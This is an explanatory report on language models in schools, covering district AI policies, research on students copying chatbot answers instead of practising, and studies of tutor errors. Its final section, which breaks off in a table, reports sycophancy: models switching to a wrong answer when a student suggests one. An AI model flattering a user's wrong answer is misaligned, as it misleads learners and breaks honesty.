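# Language models for students and for teachers: overreliance and unchecked answers in education

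## Who uses the model, when, and who checks the answer

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, are programs that produce text in reply to written requests. Students use them to answer homework questions, explain concepts and draft essays. Teachers use them to plan lessons and write exercises and tests. The models sometimes produce false answers. People also sometimes rely on a model when they need to check its output or do the work themselves, which researchers call overreliance. The harm from either problem depends partly on who is using the model and when.

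On September 2, 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced rules that treat students and teachers very differently. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI (software that produces new text or images on request). It covers nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the system, from the city's programme for two-year-olds through 8th grade (about age 13). High schools may apply to join five supervised pilots, capped at 50,000 students. One pilot tool, Edia, coaches students through mathematics problems step by step for at most 20 minutes a week. Students with disabilities and students learning English keep the tools they need.

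Under New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, teachers may keep using AI to plan lessons and for operational tasks, but not to grade, monitor behaviour or decide who moves up a year. The note also holds them "responsible for the quality, accuracy, and appropriateness of what they produce". The district's software approval process currently covers privacy and security, but the district has not yet built the capacity to review instructional effectiveness, so teachers have to catch any wrong answers that approved tools give them.

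Los Angeles restricted students more but put less in writing about teachers. Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, reports that senior administrators of the Los Angeles Unified School District blocked generative AI for every student on their own authority, and that school board members learned of it at a committee meeting. Teachers may still use AI on district devices. The block affects an estimated 378,000 students and works through web-filtering software on district laptops and tablets, as Dale explains in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. Students can still open a chatbot on their phones unless they have signed in to a district account. Until this year, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after a lesson on digital citizenship. K-12 Dive reports that the new limit covers the 2026–27 school year, and that a committee will recommend a longer-term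 policy by the end of that year.

### Two deployments

Both districts' rules depend on who receives the output, regardless of which model produces it. Uses can be distinguished more precisely by asking who reads the output first, how soon someone acts on it, and who could notice an error.

In a *student-facing deployment*, such as a tutoring program or a question-and-answer chatbot, the tool's replies go straight to the student. This is nearly always *real-time use*, meaning the student acts on the reply within seconds or minutes, while learning. Only the student is in a position to notice an error, and they probably asked because they did not know the answer.

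In an *instructor-facing deployment*, the output goes to a teacher, tutor or teaching assistant, who decides what students see. Most of these deployments involve *design-time use*, which happens before the lesson, when there is time to check the output. Instructors usually know the subject, but nothing forces them to read the output carefully.

Suppose a student has to solve 2x² − 7x + 3 = 0 and asks a chatbot at nine in the evening. The reply uses the quadratic formula and correctly finds that the number under the square root is 49 − 24 = 25, but then writes x = (−7 ± 5)/4 instead of x = (7 ± 5)/4. It therefore gives x = −1/2 or x = −3, when the solutions are 3 and 1/2. A student who remembers that a solution must make the left-hand side zero can substitute −3, get 18 + 21 + 3 = 42, and see that something is wrong, but a student who is lost will copy the answer down. An *unverified answer*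 is one that a student acts on before anyone able to judge it has checked it. Even if the reply had been right, the student could have copied it without practising anything.

Suppose the teacher asks the same model on Sunday for ten such exercises and an answer key, and the key contains the same error. If the teacher notices that the equation factors into (2x − 1)(x − 3) = 0 and corrects the key, no student sees the error. If the teacher prints the sheet unread, the key is as unverified as the chatbot's reply, and the error reaches a whole class at once with the teacher's authority behind it. In that case the students still have ten equations to solve, but the teacher has skipped working through the exercises and considering where students will stumble.

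Leading models in 2026 almost always get an equation like this right, but the example uses one because the error is easy to follow. A wrong date in a history worksheet, or a mistaken diagnosis of where a student's reasoning went wrong, would follow the same two routes and be harder to spot.

Student-facing use is usually real-time and instructor-facing use usually is not, but there are exceptions. Some tutoring services show a human tutor suggestions from a model while the student waits for a reply. This use is instructor-facing and real-time, so a competent reader can check the suggestions before they reach the student, but has only seconds to do it. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, in a November 2026 review for Stanford's AI Hub for Education, report earlier evidence that such live guidance helped less experienced and lower-rated tutors most. They also describe a trial in which human tutors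 reviewed each of the model's messages before it went to the student, which they count as both student-facing and educator-facing.

Time to check an answer does not help someone who cannot judge whether it is right. *How Teens Are Using AI* (Langreo and Baker, 2026) summarises a survey of 3,000 teenagers in which 39% of those using AI for schoolwork made flashcards with it. A student may have a week to check those cards before a test and still not recognise a false one.

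A teacher can also shape a student-facing tool in advance without checking any of its replies. In New York's Brisk Teaching pilot, the teacher chooses the text or video and sets the objectives and guardrails (design features that limit what a tutor reveals, for example by having it give hints instead of answers). The tool is still student-facing because the student is the first to read each reply.

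### Why a wrong answer reads as well as a right one

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. A 200-word reply takes a few hundred rounds.

The probabilities come from training, in which developers run the program over an enormous amount of text and adjust billions of internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. They then train it further on example answers and people's ratings, which pushes its replies towards ones that people like. These tend to be clear, well organised and helpful in tone.

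This process produces many true statements, because predicting good text about algebra takes something very much like a command of algebra. But the basic loop has no step that checks a sentence against the world. The format of a worked solution appears in the training text millions of times, while a particular fact may appear there only twice, or in conflicting versions. So an answer can be perfectly formatted and still be wrong. A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and it comes from the same process as the true statements around it.

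Suppose that in solving the quadratic, after "x = (", the model gives "7" a probability of 97% and "−7" a probability of 2%. Occasionally the software picks "−7". The model then generates the rest of the solution from text that contains this error. The arithmetic that follows is correct, since (−7 + 5)/4 equals −1/2, so the student sees several lines of sound working with one wrong character.

Newer systems make such errors less often. Many work through a problem at length before giving the final answer, often catching mistakes along the way, and some use a calculator for arithmetic or look facts up on the web. They still generate the final reply token by token, and the remaining errors look no different from before. People can listen for hesitation when they ask a human for help, but a model's "I think" or "probably" is itself predicted text and only loosely tracks the chance of error.

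### Measuring what students learn

Surveys of how many students use a model are a poor guide to how it affects them. The survey that Langreo and Baker summarise found that Black teenagers, and public-school students whose parents lack a four-year degree, were more likely than their peers to use AI only for getting answers. Comparing the grades of answer-seekers with those of other students would therefore mix the effect of the tool with the effects of family income, schooling and many other factors.

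A *randomised trial* deals with this by assigning students, classes or schools at random to a group that gets the tool or a group that does not, then giving both groups the same test. With enough students, random assignment spreads the other differences about evenly, so a gap in scores larger than chance would produce is due to the tool. Where random assignment is impractical, researchers use a quasi-experiment, which compares groups that formed in some other way and tries to adjust for how they differed at the start. Its results deserve somewhat less trust. Evidence of either kind is still scarce. Walker and colleagues found that 52 of the 1,686 papers in a repository met their standard.

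Trials use different tests, so researchers convert their results into *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are in a group. If the comparison group averages 60 points with an SD of 15, and the group with the tool averages 63, the effect is 3/15, or 0.2 SD. If scores also follow the usual bell curve, a typical student with the tool scores higher than about 58% of the comparison group. The same gain in points is a larger effect when scores are less spread out, so three points would count as 0.5 SD in a selective class with an SD of only 6.

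Researchers running trials also have to account for students who never open the tool. Bronson (2026), in *What a Year of Generative AI in Real Classrooms Is Teaching Us*, describes a North Carolina district where 98.5% of eligible students registered for an AI literacy tool and 28% used it. If 28% of the students offered a tool in a trial used it, and it raised their scores by 0.2 SD while doing nothing for the rest, the average difference between students offered the tool and students not offered it would be about 0.06 SD. That is a fair estimate of the effect of buying the tool, but it understates the effect of using it.

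A score that a student earns with the model open measures the student and the model together. If the chatbot solves the quadratic, the homework mark goes up whether or not the student can solve the next one. An *unassisted test*, taken without the model, measures what the student has learned, and a student can improve on one kind of test without improving on the other. Walker and colleagues describe a study by Contractor and Reyes in which American college students who mainly used AI to draft essays wrote better essays with it, but lost the whole advantage on a later essay written without it. That analysis was exploratory, so it does not prove that the drafting was the cause, but it shows why a trial that measures only assisted scores can mislead.

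Walker and colleagues found that students often report a better experience with AI without learning any more, so students' impressions cannot settle whether it helps them learn. Those impressions also seem mixed. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) found that 66% of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork agreed that it helps them understand the work, and 39% agreed that they feel they are missing out on learning when they use it to complete assignments.

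### How many students and teachers use these tools

That survey covered 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026, and 70% of them used AI for schoolwork. Among those users, 63% got answers from it in some form, and 25% sometimes handed in an answer unchanged, while 77% used it for help short of a direct answer, such as brainstorming or checking finished work. Only 10% of all the teenagers surveyed turned to an AI tool first when stuck.

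Of the teenagers using AI for schoolwork, 68% used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and 14% used a tutor such as Khanmigo. Most student use therefore probably happens in products with few or no guardrails.

Estimates for teachers vary more. Brenan (2026), in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, puts the share of American school educators who used AI tools last year at 59%. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) cites a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, that found 85% for the 2024–25 school year. Differences in what each survey counts as use may explain much of the gap. Education Week (2026) reports that the share of teachers using AI at least a little rose from 34% in December 2023 to 61% in July 2025. Growth seems to have stopped for now, as Langreo (2026), in *Why Teacher AI Use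 Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*, reports that use has held steady over the past year.

*Teacher AI Training Is Rising Fast* (Langreo, 2025) reports that 50% of teachers surveyed in autumn 2025 had attended at least one training session on using AI in their work. Formal guidance from schools is less common. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Ash and Senseman) describes a Gallup survey of 2,069 public-school teachers in February and March 2026, in which 18% had received formal guidance from administrators, 48% only informal guidance and 34% none. Guidance was most often missing for one-on-one instruction or tutoring, where a teacher has the least time to check answers. Some 69% had no guidance on using AI for this, compared with just under 50% for making assignments and class materials, according to K-12 Dive's account of the same survey. At least 28 states had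 published official AI guidance for schools by then, according to Bronson, so much of it has evidently not reached the classroom.

Students hear even less about checking. Common Sense Media found that 26% of teenagers had ever discussed with a teacher how to tell whether information from AI is accurate, and that 35% did not know or did not understand their school's rules on AI. Blocks on school devices, like the one in Los Angeles, do not stop all students from using AI. In the same survey, 44% of teenagers using AI for schoolwork had run into a block on a school network or device, and 59% of those had switched to a personal device. The survey asked only current users about blocks, so these figures leave out any student whom a block had stopped from using AI altogether.

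## How asking for answers displaces practice

A student can lose out by relying on a model even when every answer it gives is right. Suppose an exercise asks for the equation of the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. Working alone, the student first has to remember that parallel lines have the same slope, then find the slope of the given line. It is easy to misread that slope as 2, the number in front of x, and get y = 2x + 7. A sketch shows that this line crosses the original at (−4, −1), so the two are not parallel. The student then rearranges the given equation into y = (2/3)x + 5/3, sees that the slope is 2/3, and gets 2x − 3y + 13 = 0.

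Students probably do much of their learning while working toward an answer, as they recall facts, make errors and work out where those errors came from. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) cites psychological research showing that practice testing, including exercises like homework, improves retention and takes more mental effort than passive study.

A student who pastes an exercise into a chatbot and reads a correct solution can follow each step and feel they understand it. In a sense they do, but they only had to recognise that each step was valid, not work out which step came next, as they would to produce a solution themselves. They may not notice the difference until an exam, when they have to start a solution without help.

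Researchers call handing part of a mental task to a tool *cognitive offloading*. A student who uses a calculator for the fractions in this exercise has offloaded the arithmetic, but still has to decide what to calculate and whether the result makes sense. A chatbot can take over those decisions too. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) use Shaw and Nave's term *cognitive surrender* for adopting a model's output as one's own answer with minimal scrutiny. A student who is stuck only on the fractions can still use a chatbot for offloading alone, by asking just about the fractions.

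### A trial in a Turkish high school

The exercise about parallel lines comes from a trial in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. The researchers ran the trial in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11, from about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics.

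In every session, the teacher reviewed a topic at the board, then students practised on a set of exercises and took a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam question tested the same idea as one of the practice exercises. Practice and exam scores both counted towards students' grades, so they had a reason to want right answers in both.

The groups differed only in the practice period. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with their textbook and notes, with a plain chatbot called GPT Base, or with a tutor called GPT Tutor that gave hints. Both tools ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The school already placed students in ordinary classes at random. The main analysis excludes the honours classes, which the school did not fill at random.

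The two tools looked identical to students and differed only in their prompts, the hidden instructions the model receives before the student types anything. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, includes examples of both prompts. The GPT Base prompt contained the exercise and told the model to tutor the student through it and to follow the student's instructions carefully, so a student who asked for the solution usually got it.

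The GPT Tutor prompt was much longer. It instructed the model to ask what the student had done so far before helping, to give as little information as possible at first, and never to give the full solution. It also contained the correct answer and a list of likely mistakes, both written by teachers for that exercise. For the parallel line, it included what to say to a student who gave the slope as 2.

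The table gives average scores out of 100. The figure for each AI group is the no-AI group's average plus the estimated effect of that group's tool, adjusted for students' previous grades and other differences.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

In practice, the GPT Base group scored 48% higher than the no-AI group and the GPT Tutor group scored 127% higher, but on the exam the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the no-AI group. These percentages look large partly because the exercises were hard and average scores were low. The exam gap was 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.2 SD. A simpler, preregistered comparison found a gap of 3.5 points, which is still unlikely to be due to chance.

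The GPT Tutor group scored more than twice as high in practice as the students who had only books, but did about as well on the exam. The tutor's design therefore seems to have prevented the harm without improving what students could do alone. Both tools also narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students during practice, but not on the exam. Later trials of hint-giving tutors have had mixed results.

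In the first session, 38% of opening messages from students in the GPT Base group just repeated the question and 29% asked for the answer. By the fourth session, 26% repeated the question, 36% asked for the answer, and 9% asked for help. The most common message was "What is the answer?"

Students with GPT Tutor began in much the same way, with 31% of their opening messages repeating the question, but their approach changed as they got used to the tool. In the fourth session, 24% of their opening messages contained an attempted answer and 22% were requests for help working out the problem. They also sent more messages and spent 13% more time with the tool.

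Not all students paste in a question and ask for the answer. In the same autumn, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 315 conversations that 182 American university students had with ChatGPT-4 during quizzes in a peer-led study programme, for *Do Students Rely on AI?*. The students' messages shared little wording with the quiz questions, so most students seem to have paraphrased the questions or asked something of their own, though a paraphrased question can still be a request for the answer. Their reliance on the model was low overall, but they were new to the tool and used it for only half an hour at a time.

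After each exam in the Turkish trial, students rated how much they had learned and how well they had done. The GPT Base group scored lower than the no-AI group but rated itself no lower. The GPT Tutor group thought it had done better on the exam than the no-AI group, but it had not. Students also said how many minutes of the 30-minute exam they would give up to have the AI's help. GPT Tutor users offered nearly four minutes more than the no-AI group, and GPT Base users offered more than two minutes more. Students who find a session useful and see their practice scores rise have no reason to change how they study.

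### Whether errors or copying did the harm

Bastani and colleagues asked GPT-4 "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice exercises, and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of replies, and in 8% it used the right method but made an arithmetic error. Students who used GPT Base may have scored lower on the exam because they learned wrong methods from it, or because they copied its answers and learned little.

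The researchers tried to separate the two by comparing exercises that GPT-4 did well on with exercises it did badly on. Their estimates imply that, compared with having no AI, GPT Base raised practice scores by about 36 points on exercises that GPT-4 always got right and lowered them by about 9 points on exercises where it always used a wrong method.

The researchers found no significant sign that the GPT Base group did especially badly on the exam questions that matched those exercises, as it should have if wrong methods had also stuck in students' minds. They also argued that high school students who read a solution are more likely to notice an arithmetic error than a flawed method, because they know arithmetic well. Yet the two kinds of error lowered practice scores by about the same amount, which suggests that students copied answers without reading the working.

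By the same estimates, the loss was 3.5 points on exam questions matching exercises that GPT-4 always got right. Errors at their average rates add about 2 points, bringing the total close to the 5.4 points in the main result. This suggests that roughly two-thirds of the harm would have remained if the chatbot had never made a mistake.

These numbers have wide margins of error, though. The 3.5 points are not distinguishable from zero on their own, and arithmetic slips do show a weak link to lower exam scores. The evidence favours copying as the main cause, but wrong answers may have played a smaller part. Comparing the two tools does not separate these causes, because GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and also withheld them from students. Experiments that plant errors in a model's answers test the effect of wrong answers more directly.

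Leading models now rarely get such exercises wrong, so any harm from their errors should be mostly gone, but copying is probably more tempting. A student who copied from GPT Base in 2023 got about half the answers wrong, while one who copies from a leading model now could hand in a nearly perfect practice sheet.

### Ten years of records from one mathematics platform

The Turkish trial lasted one term and used tools that the researchers supplied. Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the same pattern in ordinary study. They analysed 3.2 million learning interactions between 2015 and 2025 on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. The interactions ranged from Grade 5 (about age 10) to college algebra.

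They compared word problems with graph problems. Word problems consist entirely of text, so a student can paste one into a chatbot and copy the answer back in seconds. Graph problems require the student to read a plot and move objects on the screen, so there is nothing to paste. If students use chatbots to get through their practice, the time they spend on word problems should fall relative to graph problems, starting around ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

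Suppose that before the release students spent an average of ten minutes on a word problem and eight on a graph problem, and that afterwards they spent seven and eight. The three-minute fall then counts as the change specific to word problems. Anything that made students hurry through all their mathematics, such as a new homework policy or declining patience, would have shortened both times and cancelled out.

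In the real data, the time that college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters after the release. It fell by 31.3% for high school students and 9.0% for middle school students, and the researchers detected no change in Grade 5. Before the release, relative time on word problems had been nearly steady. It had been rising slightly among the older students, so the estimates for them are, if anything, a little low.

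This design can show that something changed for word problems in particular, and when, but not that AI was the cause, because the researchers did not observe anyone using a chatbot. Students might have become quicker at word problems. To check, the researchers analyzed 12.2 million response times from a version of ALEKS that American colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. Some students take the test under supervision and others alone. Response times on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems when students were alone, but did not fall under supervision. If students had become quicker, the drop would have appeared in both settings, so outside help is by far the most likely explanation.

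The researchers then tested whether students still knew the material, using 6,698 answers to supervised test questions. The software had picked these questions at random, which avoids the bias that arises when a platform chooses questions to suit each student. Over the same eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a 25% fall would lower a 60% success rate to about 53%. The margin of error is wide, from a fall of 2% to one of 44%. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students looked up the answers.

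The finding on what students remembered is less certain than the finding on time. The practice records and the placement tests come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether the students who rushed their practice later failed more questions. A decline in reading skills could also lower supervised scores without AI being involved, and it would hurt results on word problems more than on graph problems. However, results on the two kinds of question had risen and fallen together before ChatGPT appeared. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there. It is unclear which way that would bias them, since the result suggests that students are learning less on the company's own product.

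The distinction between problems that students can easily paste into a language model and problems that are harder to paste is also becoming outdated. Many current models can read an image of a graph, and some can operate a web browser, so students can now get help with both kinds.

### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

Strömberg and colleagues studied a longer period and tools that students chose themselves. They combined 30 months of school records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China with a June 2025 survey that asked when each student first used generative AI. Teachers told students to check the registration dates in their apps before answering. About 80% had used generative AI by the time of the survey, mostly Chinese products such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

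The study compared changes in students' results after they started using AI with changes over the same months among students who never did. After six months, homework scores had risen by 18% and the average time per assignment had dropped from 64 minutes to 45, but scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. The effect on entrance exams took about two years to reach its full size, when scores were 24% lower for high school and 18% lower for college. Monthly exam scores fell most in social science subjects, by 27%, and least in Chinese, by 9%.

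These losses are very large by the standards of education research. The monthly exam loss is 1.4 SD, or about 0.7 SD when measured against the spread of scores within a single subject. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a review of 747 trials of educational programmes in which the median effect was 0.10 SD. Even the smaller figure would mean that starting to use a chatbot does about seven times as much harm as a typical programme does good, which would be surprising.

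One reason to doubt the result is that students chose whether and when to start using AI. The method assumes that, without AI, users would have followed the same trend as the fifth of students who never used it. But a student who was losing interest in school might well have started using AI at about the same time, and the method would then count the whole decline as an effect of AI. Students' memories of when they started are also imperfect, even with registration dates to help.

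The differences among AI users are harder to attribute to other causes. The researchers classed 81% of users as probable homework outsourcers, because they finished far faster than the fastest students without AI, got high homework scores and did poorly in exams. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users had only small losses, and their earlier results had been no different from other users'. So the harm appears to come with skipping the work, although students who keep putting in the time may differ from the rest in ways that don't show in their earlier grades.

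The estimated loss after five months of use also shrank, from around 25% for early 2023 to around 16% by June 2025. Students or teachers may be adapting.

### Trials in which chatbot users learned more

Other experiments point in the opposite direction. In spring 2025 Contractor and Reyes invited students at Middlebury, an American liberal arts college, to take part in "a study on learning", with no mention of AI. The 211 who came had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write an essay on it. The researchers let a randomly chosen group use AI and gave them ChatGPT accounts. The others could use ordinary websites. Both groups took tests without help.

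On a test immediately afterwards, students without AI scored 56.3%, and students with access to it scored 7.2 percentage points higher, a gain of 0.28 SD. On unannounced assessments a week later, the gain had shrunk to 3.9 points, or 0.21 SD, and was only weakly distinguishable from chance. Some students broke the rules during the first test, more of them in the AI group. When the researchers excluded rule-breakers in various ways, the gain on that test ranged from 0.15 to 0.27 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

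Walker and colleagues describe a similar result from Anand and Idan (2026). American college students who used general-purpose chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better on later assessments taken without AI, and those who were good at prompting the model and checking its output learned the most. Fischer reports another trial, in which access to an AI tutor produced a gain of 0.23 SD. Students with unrestricted access did 0.21 SD better than those with restricted access, which does not fit a simple rule that less help means more learning.

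Walker and colleagues report that AI helped Brazilian undergraduates in a study by Barcaui (2025) finish a presentation more quickly, but that these students did worse on a surprise test of the concepts.

*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) reports two laboratory experiments, held in Germany in June 2024, in which 176 university students learned to program with or without a language model. Participants could not copy and paste in the first experiment, in case that changed how they used the model, but could in the second. Neither experiment showed a significant effect on overall learning.

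The same researchers also studied 113 graduate students in two Python courses at a Dutch university in spring 2023. They could not see who used ChatGPT, so they generated 50 ChatGPT solutions to each homework question and measured how closely each student's code resembled the nearest one. Heavier past use by this measure was associated with lower grades on later questions. The measure detects use only when students handed in code like ChatGPT's, so it misses those who used it only for explanations.

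### Whether explaining and producing have different effects

These results may conflict because some students ask the model for explanations and others have it produce the work. When Lehmann and colleagues looked more closely at their experiments, they found that students who had the model solve exercises got through more topics but understood each one less well, while students who asked for explanations covered no more topics but understood them better. If a trial contains both kinds of student, the effects can cancel out.

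Contractor and Reyes read the chat logs of the students who used AI and sorted them by type of use. About 61% only had the model work with them, mostly by explaining concepts. Another 9% only had it do the work, and 27% did both. The 9% were the essay drafters, whose essays were 1.50 SD above the no-AI group's at first but 0.14 SD below a week later, when they wrote alone. The explanation group was 0.34 SD ahead on the first test and still 0.24 SD ahead a week later.

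This evidence is exploratory in both cases. The students chose how to use the model, and the ones who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the topic or better at studying. Nine per cent of the AI users in a trial this size is only a handful of people, so the estimates for them are very rough. The students who did best on the first test, 0.58 SD ahead of the no-AI group, had the model both explain and write, which fits the theory badly.

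Stronger evidence would come from trials that randomly steer students towards one kind of use. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that did this with the same underlying tool, for example by giving students a tutor that withholds answers or by requiring them to take notes. Steering students towards doing their own thinking raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD in four of them, including the Turkish trial. In the fifth, a structured tutor did no better than plain ChatGPT. In the sixth, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores, which fits the theory poorly because less copying should have meant more learning.

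It may also matter whether the model takes over the skill that the test measures. In Turkey, students had the model solve equations and were then tested on solving equations. At Middlebury, the tests covered facts about a topic, and AI mainly replaced some of the writing. Students with access to AI spent the same total time, but a smaller share of it writing and a larger share reading and searching. That shift could help on a test of facts but hurt in a course that teaches writing. None of these trials was designed to test these possibilities.

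Students seem to understand the difference between having AI explain things and having it do the work. When Middlebury students were asked how AI affects learning in college, 40% of those whose answers the researchers could code mentioned that it explains things, and 43% mentioned that it lets people skip the work. They were worse at judging the size of the effect. Students who had not had AI thought it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual gain. Those who had used it guessed 3.0 points, close to the actual gain.

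Students who know the difference may not act on it. The Middlebury students earned lottery tickets for every correct test answer, had little else to do for 35 minutes, and mostly asked for explanations. The Chinese students had to hand in homework every week, and four in five of those who used AI appear to have let it do the homework.

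## What happens when a student is given a wrong answer

A student who copies an answer from a language model loses practice. A wrong answer can do further harm, but only if the student does not notice the error and then repeats it in the next exercise, in revision notes or in an exam.

Suppose a student reads 200 replies from an AI tutor over a term, and 10 of them contain an error. If the student catches 2, the other 8 end up in their notes and homework. That number would fall to about 4 if the model made half as many errors, or if the student caught 6 of the original 10. The harm therefore depends on the student's checking as well as the model's accuracy, and it need not shrink as models improve if students check less.

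The Turkish trial left unclear how much of the harm came from GPT-4's errors. Other researchers have studied the steps one at a time, often by planting errors.

### How often models err when they teach

*GenAI and the Mirage of Personalised Learning for All* (Alimardani and Jane, 2025) gives a detailed record of the mistakes made by SmartTest, a chatbot the researchers built for a criminal law course at the University of Wollongong in Australia. SmartTest asked students questions written by a lecturer and gave hints when they went wrong. Its hidden prompt included a guide to the right answers, so the model did not have to rely on its own knowledge of Australian law. The researchers sometimes rewrote the prompt more than 20 times before a class used it.

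Between 26 and 43 students tried SmartTest in each of five rounds in late 2023. In the first three rounds they discussed a short invented case, for example arguing whether the accused was guilty of theft. In the University of Wollongong's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class*, the same two researchers report that between 40% and 54% of these conversations contained at least one piece of inaccurate, misleading or incorrect feedback. The share fell to between 6% and 27% in the last two rounds, which used short-answer questions, such as what the maximum sentencing discount is for a guilty plea. Sometimes SmartTest confirmed a wrong answer and then gave the right one. Errors were still common in the third round, when the researchers had set the model's randomness to zero.

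The tutors went through the correct answers with each class afterwards, so students did not leave with unverified answers. Few students using a chatbot at home have anyone to do that.

At LMU Munich, 70 students in an introductory statistics course took a mock exam in January 2024 and received written feedback from GPT-4. For each exercise, the software gave the model the question, the correct answer, the marking guidelines and the student's answer. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, read all 2,389 pieces of feedback and found errors in about 7% of them. They defined errors broadly, including anything likely to confuse a first-semester student. The average student received about 34 pieces of feedback, so at this rate two or three of them would have contained errors.

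The law figures are not directly comparable with the statistics figure, because Alimardani and Jane counted whole conversations, while Herklotz and colleagues counted single pieces of feedback. If each reply has a 7% chance of containing an error, and the errors are independent, a conversation of eight replies has a 1 − 0.93⁸ = 44% chance of containing at least one. The law chatbot may therefore have been no worse per reply than the statistics feedback, even though its figures look far worse. Even with a low error rate per reply, most students who use a tutor regularly may meet an error.

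Both studies used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so these rates describe an old model, not current ones. Alimardani and Jane later took exchanges in which SmartTest had given poor feedback and replayed them with OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, the latest being GPT-4.5. The newer models did not do consistently better, which is somewhat surprising because testing them only on exchanges where GPT-4 had failed should have favored them. The replay does not give an error rate for the newer models, though, and even GPT-4.5 is no longer close to the frontier.

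In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) tested a later model, GPT-5.1, on standard multiple-choice questions on basic physics concepts. They gave it a screenshot of each question 100 times and allowed it to reply with only a single letter. The model chose the right letter 76% of the time on 20 mechanics questions and 57% of the time on 26 questions about electricity and magnetism. It answered 22 of the 46 questions correctly in all 100 attempts.

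On two of the mechanics questions, the model chose the same wrong letter all 100 times. A student who doubts an answer may ask again and take a matching reply as confirmation, but asking again would not have exposed these errors. A student who typed the question out and let the model work through it would probably see fewer errors than Deutsch and Oca did, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. None of these studies tested a tutor running on a leading model from late 2026, which would probably make far fewer errors on school and first-year material.

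Many students will not be using a leading model, though. *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* (2026) reports that smaller models were unreliable on university-level multiple-choice questions, while GPT models were more accurate but still made errors. In a user study, chatbot output helped students on some tasks and hindered them on others.

Judging a student's solution is also different from solving the exercise, because a tutor has to follow reasoning that may be muddled or may reach the right answer by an unusual route. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggled to locate the first mistake in a student's solution even when the prompt included a correct solution. It also cites earlier work in which models gave more reliable feedback when they verified the student's solution before writing a hint.

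*Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025) describes a system that gave feedback on Physics Olympiad problems. Of 36 pieces of feedback, 9 were wrong. Some contained calculation errors or incorrect physics. In two cases the system marked a correct approach as wrong because the student had drawn the axes in an unconventional way.

A tutor can also teach badly without making any false statement. *EduWild* (2026) studied chatbots that teachers had configured themselves. In tests of the ten most used, with American college students, the prevalence of skipping or losing the teacher's planned structure was 43.9%, and the prevalence of overloading the student with information was 39.7%. Adding software that steered each reply cut overload to 7.6%, but reduced skipped or lost structure only to 32.2%.

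### Tutors that confirm a student's mistake

Students often ask a chatbot to check an answer they already have, and the way they ask can change the reply. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to adjust its answers to fit the user's stated view, even when that view is wrong.

In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) measured this by giving 14,042 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, including history, mathematics and law, to five OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. One version of each prompt contained only the question. Others began with a line such as "Is it C?", naming a right or wrong answer, or with a line naming two answers the student was choosing between.

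The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, answered 68% of questions correctly when the prompt contained no suggestion. Its accuracy rose by up to 14.7 percentage points, to about 83%, when the student mentioned the right answer, and fell by up to 15 points, to about 53%, when the student mentioned only wrong ones. The gap between these two cases was about 8 points for GPT-4o.

Arvin also recorded the probabilities that GPT-4.1-nano gave to each letter. The table shows them for one question whose correct answer is B.

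| Answer | No suggestion | "Is it C?" | Student choosing between A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B (correct) | 63.7% | 1% | 0% |
| C | 20.7% | 98.9% | 0% |
| D | 14.2% | 0% | 99.9% |

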